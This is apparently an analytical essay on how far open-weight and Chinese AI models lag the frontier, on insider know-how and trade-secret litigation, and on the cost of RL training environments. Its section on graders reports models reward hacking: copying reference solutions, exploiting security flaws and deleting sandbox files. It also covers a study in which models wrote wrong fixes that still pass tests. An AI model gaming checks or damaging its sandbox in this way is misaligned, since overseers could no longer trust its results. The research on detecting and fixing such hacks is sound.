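The four-month figure is the most widely comparable because it uses an index that combines many benchmarks, but it comes from a lenient rule. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent leading model that wasn't significantly better. The open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated resamplings of the benchmark scores. If the open model must instead have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months.

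A rough check supports the longer figure. The average gap was 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

All these measurements probably understate the distance to the best closed models that exist, since developers don't release everything they have. They also compare release dates, and a developer may release a model some time after finishing it, as with o1.

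It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025 and slightly more in 2026, while AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months during 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's April results, in which the American lead widens, with Artificial Analysis's index, on which it stays fairly steady.

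Kimi K3's standing relative to American models changed quickly. At its release in July 2026, it appeared to match the best American models on published benchmarks, though scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* warned against taking those results at face value. In cyber tests the same month, the UK and US government institutes found a wide gap. K3 never took full control of the target program in 41 attempts at developing an exploit, while the leading models did so in 20 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

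The latest scores are worse for Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, 47. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts renting chips in Asia and American developers make distillation harder. This is a forecast, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its index in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. But if the gap widens after these two measures, it will suggest that Chinese developers had relied more on chips and rivals' outputs than on knowing the methods.

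Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to summarizing the gap between open and closed models in one number, because it hides which capabilities the open models have matched. GLM-5.2's results support this objection.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Developers with less compute could keep up if they used it better. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considers three ways to do so: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distilling the leaders' models. It doubts that all three together make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Some developers face a gap that large, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba can afford more.

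If a new method doubles everyone's efficiency, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. A poorer developer can narrow the gap only with something that helps it more than it helps the leaders.

Developers with few chips might be more inventive. They have a strong reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and a failed experiment costs them less than a failed run would cost a company training a model many times larger. DeepSeek was in this position when it developed its compressed cache and its RL method.

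However, most of a developer's compute goes into experiments, so a richer developer can test more ideas. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also bring larger gains at larger scale. The leading developers can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, about a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living.

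Epoch AI adds that the rich developers invented the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. It concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute, as the Transformer's small original experiments suggest, but considers it significant that they still came from rich developers.

Leading companies also benefit from copying, and researchers move to the richer companies as well as away from them. For a sense of scale, the essay cites an economics paper in which a company's market value rose by 2 to 3 per cent when firms with similar technology increased their research spending by 10 per cent. Market value is a poor measure of compute efficiency, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but the effect is far less than tenfold.

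Distillation is the exception, because it mostly helps the follower. A severalfold gain wouldn't close a tenfold gap by itself, but efficiency gains multiply. If distillation were worth a factor of 4 and copying a factor of 2, a developer that did both would shrink the gap from 10 times to 1.25 times. Nobody has measured either factor well enough to rule this out. The essay says that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could upset its conclusion.

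### What a short lag could mean

A lag of half a year doesn't prove that secrets are short-lived, because a shortage of compute alone could produce it even if everyone knew the same methods. On the MIT figures, a model trained with a tenth of the compute scores 0.79 lower in log-odds. The best score in the data rose by 2.5 in the 19 months between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, so the top models took about six months to gain 0.79. GPT-4 was already out when Llama 2 70B was released, so the true frontier moved more slowly, which would make the expected lag longer. Compute may therefore leave little of the lag for secrecy to explain.

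The leaders may instead have important secrets, and the followers may make up for not knowing them by distilling the leaders' models or tuning their own for public tests.

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, fits several of these explanations. Epoch AI estimates that it took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. At the usual rate of shared progress, that gap accounts for a factor of about 1.7 in compute, which leaves a factor of more than 6 to explain. Moonshot AI may have had better methods or better data, or it may have learned a lot from other companies' models. GPT-5 may also have needed much less compute than the estimate.

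The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier moves. The frontier has gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since reasoning models arrived, while non-reasoning models gained only 6. A gap of 8 points would be 16 months of progress at the slower pace and 7 at the faster one. The lag can therefore shrink by half even if the difference between the models, and the secrecy around them, stays the same.

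Comparing developers that both have plenty of compute avoids some of these problems. xAI released Grok 4 a month before OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took 7.6 times as much compute to train as GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150. Unless these estimates are badly wrong, OpenAI had better methods or better data than xAI.

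## What insiders report, and how know-how leaves with staff

Employees of the leading developers can see directly what outsiders can only infer from statistics, but they sign agreements not to talk about it. An outside researcher who knows many of these employees has tried to estimate how much outsiders don't know.

### An estimate of 2.5 months

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* is a 2026 essay by Buck and Anders from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Anders edited it heavily, but the opinions are Buck's. Buck's median guess is that a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that normally comes with it, would be as useful as a crystal ball showing everything Buck would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months.

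"Useful" here means useful for making AI go well, which excludes much of what a competitor would want. A learning rate that saves millions of dollars is almost useless in this sense if it wouldn't change what a safety researcher does. The figure also depends on how much Buck already hears from talking to staff at the frontier developers all the time and following rumours, which occasionally includes what sound like leaks of important secrets. Someone who only reads published papers would gain more from the job.

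Buck thinks the most valuable private information is about safety work. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains a model to behave well, what goes wrong, and how the company fixes it. Very little is public about how frontier developers do character training, or how they combine safety training with the RL that makes models more capable. Employees also learn how their organisation works and which colleagues they would trust to make good decisions under pressure. That isn't really secret, but outsiders find it hard to judge.

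Insiders' second advantage is early knowledge of what new models can do. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and until then outsiders didn't know how good it was. Competition has since shortened such delays. Insiders also misjudge capabilities. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it, and DeepSeek-V3 was better than most employees of American developers expected.

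Algorithms and architectures come last. Buck argues that the companies have few big secrets about them, given that open-weight models aren't far behind despite less compute and worse data. Buck also doubts that such secrets matter much for safety, and thinks none of the published architecture changes since GPT-1 are important for understanding alignment (how to make models do what their developers intend).

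Buck does give some counterexamples, all of which are now fairly public. Before DeepMind published its scaling laws in 2022, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to divide compute between a larger model and more text. OpenAI's staff probably learned well before outsiders that more RL on long, multi-step tasks wouldn't be enough for massive gains. For about ten months before it released o1, OpenAI also kept quiet about using RL to train reasoning.

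Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about RL for reasoning. If that is true, employees can underrate their own secrets. The estimate rests partly on the similar median answer Buck got from company staff, so this would weaken the case for it. Staff could judge ordinary secrets correctly and still underrate the few that matter most.

The 2.5-month figure is one well-informed person's guess. Buck isn't very sure of it and would like somebody to run a proper survey. The argument about open-weight models is also weaker than it looks because, as Buck admits in a footnote, distillation makes their methods seem closer to the frontier than they are.

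One reader who commented on the essay pointed out that employees learn by running their own experiments and questioning colleagues who have run others, so working there teaches them more than passive access to the same information would. Collins found much the same with lasers. Another reader thought the gap between open and closed models is larger than it appears, because open developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks and are more likely to train on material that resembles the tests. This reader still agreed that closed developers have few secret methods, and attributed their lead mostly to compute. A third asked why companies guard character training so closely, and someone replied that it is already fairly open, since OpenAI and Anthropic both write about how they want their models to behave.

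Some insiders have put a higher value on the secrets. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details of the company's technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the police. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager there, then warned the board that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign powers from stealing its secrets, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. He was promoting his own start-up, so he had reason to exaggerate.

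### How know-how moves between companies

The simplest way for a company to get a rival's know-how is to hire people who have it. Caixin Global's *Chinese Engineers Emerge as Prized Assets in Silicon Valley's AI Race* (2025) describes xAI, Meta and OpenAI competing for the same top Chinese engineers. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives allegedly left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession. Other people take what they know into their own companies. For example, several researchers who wrote the GPT-3 paper founded Anthropic in 2021.

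Gossip spreads know-how even when nobody changes jobs. Buck often hears the best gossip about one developer from friends at another, and says some companies are pretty good at tracking rumours about their competitors. A secret may reach rival developers long before it reaches the public. That would fit the rumour that Anthropic had its own reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

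California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, makes it unusually hard to stop employees from leaving for a competitor. The state has a strong policy against non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a rival for some time after they leave. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that the state's courts also reject the argument of inevitable disclosure. In many other places, a company can argue that a former employee in a very similar job will inevitably use its secrets. A Californian court rejected this argument in 2002 because accepting it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete.

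Companies can place stricter limits on departing staff abroad. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some staff in Britain under non-competes of up to a year. Since open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by roughly four to eight months, much of what an engineer knows could be out of date after a year away.

### xAI's lawsuits

American law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because it isn't generally known or easy to find out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The law firm Beck Reed Riden argues in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that the weights of frontier models and the private methods that produced them easily qualify. A method stops qualifying once another developer publishes it, so the open reports from DeepSeek and others reduce what closed developers can protect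 in court.

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, tests how far this protection goes. The company sued in August 2025 for breach of a confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to data, and fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that xAI accused Li of stealing its "entire code base". Li had accepted a job at OpenAI.

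Judge Rita Lin gave xAI most of what it wanted within a week. Her *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and passwords. It also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. Until then, he couldn't discuss generative AI with a competitor's employees, suppliers or customers.

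For a while, the ban worked much like a non-compete, in a state that rejects such agreements. But it would end once the files were gone, and Li would still remember what he had learned at xAI. The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court extended it. Li was also still under criminal investigation by the FBI in February 2026, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*.

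xAI did much worse when it sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had poached its employees and encouraged them to steal source code and other secrets. In its formal answer, OpenAI (2025) called this false and said that it recruits lawfully. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. In Mondaq's account, xAI had essentially asked the court to infer that OpenAI must have benefited, because people had taken confidential material and then moved to similar jobs there. Under Californian law, merely possessing a secret isn't misappropriation. xAI had to show that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used one.

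xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about Li, and Lin dismissed that too on 15 June. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. Lin called further attempts "futile" and did not let xAI amend its complaint again. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

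This lets a lot of know-how move legally. A candidate can describe past work in an interview, and the new employer takes little risk by listening, as long as it doesn't ask for secrets or use stolen files.

Even if xAI won an appeal, it would still have to prove that OpenAI had used what Li allegedly took. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be among the hardest questions in such cases. The finished model would help little, since many training choices can't be worked out from the weights. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence about whether any of xAI's know-how reached OpenAI.

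### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The case over Google's secrets went better in court because prosecutors could show exactly which files Ding had taken. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how, from May 2022, he copied internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files and was also running Zhisuan, a start-up in Shanghai he had founded without telling Google. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 cited experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

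The indictment sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. Three cover the design and software of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, two cover the machines and software it built around another company's graphics chips, and two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between servers. None covers a model's architecture, training data or training settings. The case therefore shows what Google treats as secret about the machinery for training and serving models, but provides no direct evidence of the value of a training recipe.

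Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets. The jury had to mark which ones it thought were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

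In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions but threw out the espionage ones. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria reasoned that no evidence at the trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government, and that by late 2023 Ding seemed to want to "make money off the Chinese government". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge sentenced Ding in September to about a year in prison and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort".

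Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions. Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three affiliates. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital.

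Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan is now defunct. The case does not show whether the documents, together with Ding's experience, would have been enough to rebuild Google's system.

### How developers guard against their own staff

Google's security systems already logged file transfers, limited network access for employees travelling in China, and raised an alarm if someone seemed to log in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was working there. Google discovered this from camera footage later that month. It found the original uploads only in late December, about 19 months after they began, when it learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing.

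Google also limited the documents to staff whose work related to them. Such limits can't stop someone like Ding, whose job gave him legitimate access. AI companies in general don't seem to restrict information very tightly. Buck guesses that an ordinary technical employee learns more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. Tighter limits would make it harder for researchers to learn from each other's failed experiments.

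Developers can also delay publication, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and DeepMind did with Gopher. This slows rivals who rely on papers, but know-how can still spread through staff who leave or talk.

More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring people to investigate threats, including those from their own employees. Huxiu reports counts by Revelio Labs, a company that analyses job postings. By November 2026, Anthropic had advertised 33 jobs related to insider threats that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's count rose from nine to 22 in a year. The numbers are small, and some of the increase may just reflect the companies' fast growth.

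The job requirements have changed too. In early 2024, OpenAI wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. In 2026, it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, and offered a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. The senior investigator's work includes piecing together evidence from computer logs, access records and interviews, and checking suppliers. Anthropic's insider-risk investigators also conduct sensitive interviews, and must know how to use Claude to speed up their work. The change in OpenAI's requirements is better evidence of growing concern than the counts are, though the senior job might be an addition to the earlier one.

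In October 2026, someone found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an OpenAI executive meeting room. TechSpot reported that month that authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding it, and that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. A recording of executives' conversations could reveal plans and perhaps research results, but it would be a poor way to steal anything as detailed as training code.

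Outside companies are another weak point. Hackers have breached Mercor, a data supplier. Cathedral, a security start-up taking part in an Anthropic programme for finding security flaws, got into third-party software that Anthropic uses to manage personnel, customers and IT. Within 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agents had reached meeting notes, pay records and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the intrusion affected only a limited number of systems and didn't reach its weights or code. Messages about an unreleased model are the kind of information that Buck says outsiders usually don't get.

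OpenAI has also dismissed people over alleged leaks. It fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, a decision he considers political. On 1 October 2026 it fired three safety researchers. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. According to Huxiu, its investigators searched the researchers' personal phones and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. All three deny leaking anything, and the messages are gone, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

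Buck's estimate of 2.5 months assumes employees keep talking to outside researchers. Buck expects insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition pushes companies to release models sooner. Buck thinks it may then grow a great deal if one company pulls far ahead and the gossip stops. Dismissals like these could stop it earlier. That would probably hurt outside safety researchers more than competitors, who can still hire insiders.

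## Whether collecting training data needs new inventions

If Buck is right that the leading developers have few big secrets about algorithms and architectures, much of their remaining know-how may be about data. How quickly rivals could match it depends on what gathering more data takes. It might take new science (methods nobody has found yet), new engineering (people know roughly what to build but still have to make it work), or only money and good managers. In the last case, a rival with a budget could soon do the same.

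Much of the public evidence comes from people who work in the industry. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), an Epoch AI article by Barber and Denain, draws on interviews with nine people and written replies from nine others. They work at frontier developers, newer developers and start-ups that build RL environments. The article quotes them anonymously, and those who sell environments have a reason to describe their work as valuable and difficult.

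### A spreadsheet, a task and a grader

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at office work. Engineers build a copy of Excel that the model can operate. This copy is the environment, which determines what actions the model can take (open a file, edit a cell, insert a table) and what happens when it takes them. A task gives the model a goal, such as making a pivot table of revenue by region from raw sales data. The grader compares the model's table with a reference solution and returns a score.

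One spreadsheet copy can support hundreds of tasks. In programming, an environment often contains only one task, such as fixing a particular bug, because setting up a copy of a software project is fairly cheap.

None of this needs new science, and building the copy is ordinary software engineering. One founder told Barber and Denain that when writing the tasks, knowing the field and being good at prompting matter more than knowing machine learning. A researcher at a newer developer thought a heavy user of AI coding tools might know the limits of current models better than an AI researcher.

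### What tasks and environments cost

Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a simple website replica costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack. Tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each, though a very complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. Two founders independently said that customers pay four to five times more for exclusive rights.

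At these prices, 10,000 tasks cost $2 million to $20 million. If each replica supports 200 tasks, the developer also needs 50 replicas, which cost another $1 million to $15 million. If the usual prices are for non-exclusive sales, exclusive rights could raise the cost of the tasks alone to between $8 million and $100 million.

The compute may cost more than the tasks. Barber and Denain quote an estimate of $2,400 per task, which comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. (This is Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, not the Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) They assumed that the model makes 64 attempts at each task, that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15, the price of xAI's Grok 4. One training run then costs

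$$64 \times \frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 15 = 480$$

dollars per task. If the developer uses each task in five runs, the total is $2,400, or $24 million for 10,000 tasks. On these figures it makes little sense to save money by buying bad tasks, because they waste compute that costs more than the tasks do.

Mechanize sells environments, and its assumptions strengthen the case for buying expensive ones. The figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt was a forecast for a year later; attempts at frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 at the time. The $15 is the price xAI charged its customers, not the cost of producing the tokens. If producing them cost $3 per million, the compute for 10,000 tasks would cost $4.8 million, less than a quarter of the price of the most expensive batch.

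Either way, a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford 10,000 tasks. The leading developers can buy many more. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, and $1 billion would pay for 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. That is still small next to OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026, which Barber and Denain put at around $19 billion.

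Rivals can also buy from the same suppliers. The analysts Kourabi and Patel think that Surge, a large data supplier, sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai, though they don't document the sales. They also think access to RL environments played a large part in the progress of two of these developers' 2025 models. If they are right, a developer's data methods can reach rivals through its suppliers unless it pays for exclusivity.

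### Keeping quality up

Interviewees said the bottleneck was maintaining quality while making more tasks. One founder said finding experts isn't that hard, but "managing them and doing quality control is hard". A researcher worried about how to motivate contractors and how to tell whether they were secretly using a language model to do the work. One founder's company could have earned more if it could have produced good tasks faster. Another interviewee complained that suppliers often use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training.

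These are mostly management problems, but a developer can't solve them just by spending more. Somebody has to recognise bad tasks, and people seem to learn how to do that mainly from experience with current models. Some of this skill is what Collins calls tacit knowledge.

Anthropic and OpenAI organise the work differently, according to Kourabi and Patel. Anthropic uses more than a dozen environment suppliers, requires them to follow set technical standards and has built a platform for dealing with them. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and is building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins.

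### Graders that models can cheat

Interviewees consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important sign of quality. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model in the spreadsheet environment might find the reference solution in another folder and copy it. One founder said ruling this out takes many rounds of checking.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models that were supposed to fix software found the finished fix in the project's stored history or copied working code from elsewhere on the disk. The researchers deleted these leftovers and protected the tests from changes. Some of the agents DeepSeek trained for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and others wrecked their sandboxes by deleting essential files. DeepSeek restricted what each sandbox could reach and treated a crash as a failed attempt.

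Such repairs are engineering and can be quick. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites the maintainers of one set of programming tasks, who repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, less than an hour each. Rajan then sampled 100 of the remaining tasks and found that a model could still cheat on 23.

Graders also become less reliable as models improve. Rajan asked models to write wrong fixes that would still pass the tests for 49 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22 per cent of the bugs and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58 per cent. These figures treat a fix as wrong if its behaviour differs at all from that of the correct fix. The figures fall to 8 and 22 per cent if only differences on cases described in the bug report count.

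Deliberate attacks probably overstate how often models cheat in training. Rajan also examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding model. An AI reviewer judged 6.9 per cent of them to be wrong fixes, compared with 5.4 per cent in a second training set. No human checked these judgements, and a second AI reviewer found more errors in the first set.

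Automatic repair works only if the repairs are checked. When a model wrote new tests to close the loopholes, 62 per cent of them rejected the correct fix. Running each test on both the correct fix and the wrong one solves most of this problem, and Rajan got working tests this way for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

It isn't clear how much harm leaky graders do. Rajan cites an experiment in which such graders changed a model's score on new problems by only 0.2 points. But that experiment used simple programming exercises, where a model has less room to cheat than in a long task with access to files and the internet.

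### Finding the right difficulty

A model learns nothing from tasks it never solves, so interviewees wanted it to solve each task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time.

A developer with more compute can learn from harder tasks because it can make more attempts at each one. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, eight attempts have only a 15 per cent chance of including at least one success ($1 - 0.98^8$), but 64 attempts have a 73 per cent chance.

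Finding suitable tasks also takes compute. Alibaba's Qwen3 used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of RL, according to Patel and AJ's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible without being beyond it, and together the questions had to cover many subjects. Software can do much of this sorting. *KARL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions from collections of documents, drops questions that the model answers correctly on almost all or almost none of its attempts. A separate AI agent then looks for ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers.

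### Tasks that models write themselves

Developers can avoid much of the cost of human task-writers by having models produce the tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives unusually exact numbers for the agent tasks DeepSeek used:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing material |
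| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing material |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Generated | Written by models |

If DeepSeek had bought these 85,267 tasks for $200 to $2,000 each, they would have cost between $17 million and $171 million.

For the general tasks, an AI agent collected data on a subject such as travel and stored it in a database. It wrote tools for searching the database. Then it wrote an easy task, a program that solved the task and another that checked the solution. If the check failed, the agent corrected the programs. It then made the task harder in steps. One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels or restaurants, and with a spending limit that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions is hard, but a program can easily check whether a given plan meets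 them. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

A model can use this method to write tasks that it usually can't solve. In a sample of 50 such tasks, an earlier version of V3.2 solved 12 per cent on the first attempt and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62 per cent.

DeepSeek also tested whether the tasks were useful by taking a copy of V3.2 that had been through supervised fine-tuning and giving it RL on the generated tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use. The earlier version, whose RL had covered only search and programming, showed no such improvement. This is good evidence that the choice of tasks matters, although the two models differed in other ways.

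Programming tasks are easier to collect, because programmers have already written the problems and the tests. Kourabi and Patel describe an open pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from the website GitHub. It kept those with a clear description and suitable tests, then ran the tests before and after each change. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5 per cent of the original changes.

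By September 2026 DeepSeek was training its model to write better tasks, with rewards for difficulty and correctness. For V4.1-Flash's programming tasks, one agent chose a project and designed the task, and another set up the task and removed traces of the answer. Several more agents attempted it, an inspector looked for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixed what the inspector found. DeepSeek says it introduced no new post-training algorithms for this model and credits better data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains". This is DeepSeek's judgement of its own work, but few developers have said as plainly that data engineering matters more than new algorithms.

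Academic researchers have built similar systems cheaply. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports producing 105 accepted tasks for about $114, or $1.08 each, not counting the cost of evaluating them. Even at $200, a task from a supplier costs about 185 times as much. V4.1-Flash solved only 54 of the 105 tasks.

These systems differ mainly in how they check tasks. *AutoGym* (2026) plans the solution before writing the task, and criticises earlier generators for writing a task before establishing that it has a solution software can verify. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a task enters the training set only if its reference solution gets full marks. To expose faults, *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) has a mixture of models make six attempts at each task, three of them with hints. A newcomer can copy all these ideas, and training on generated tasks can work well. *QUEST* (2026)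 used only generated tasks to train a research assistant that came close to or beat closed ones on eight benchmarks.

Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that within about a year developers would turn away from generated tasks and pay a few thousand dollars for each handmade one. DeepSeek instead turned toward generated tasks, and the prices Barber and Denain heard five months later were mostly lower. Frontier developers may still need more handmade tasks than their followers, who can use a stronger model to generate tasks. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), for example, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write and repair its tasks.

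### Better text or better algorithms

The same question applies to pre-training text, on a larger scale. Researchers usually call the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score "algorithmic progress". In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of this fall comes from better data. Millidge notes that Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's much older Llama 2, though its architecture and training setup are almost the same. Qwen3's developers used more text, including a great deal of generated mathematics, code and questions similar to those in benchmarks.

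Millidge admitted to relying mostly on experience and proposed an experiment that would combine old and new training methods with old and new data at a fixed amount of compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small version of this experiment. The experimenters took one public training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

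The text changed a lot over those years. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection contained pages from a scrape of the whole web, chosen by a small model trained to predict which text would improve performance.

Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12. Replacing the 2019 training recipe with the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains were fully independent, they would multiply to a factor of about 44. But the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so the two gains seem to overlap a good deal, even though the post calls them mostly independent.

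Which text is better also depends on the test. A 2020s collection called the Pile, which added scientific papers, code and patents, gave worse results than the 2019 text. The experimenters attributed this to the benchmarks, which mainly involve ordinary English prose.

The factor of 12 can't be reliably applied to frontier models. The largest runs in the experiment used $10^{19}$ operations, about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. The experimenters point out that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while large ones may benefit from more text even if some of it is poor. Many architecture changes are also meant to keep very large runs stable, so a small run can't show their value. The experiment also didn't cover expert-written or generated text, both of which developers now spend a lot of money on.

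Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, accepts that better data probably explains most of the progress but isn't sure that the estimates fit this explanation. Some studies try to exclude models trained on generated text or on other models' outputs, and still find very fast progress. Ho's other explanation is that a few inventions become more valuable as compute grows. In an MIT experiment, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* adds that most of the other inventions the MIT team tested had small effects, totaling less than a factor of 10. But the team extrapolated its results to runs about 100,000 times larger than any it had tried.

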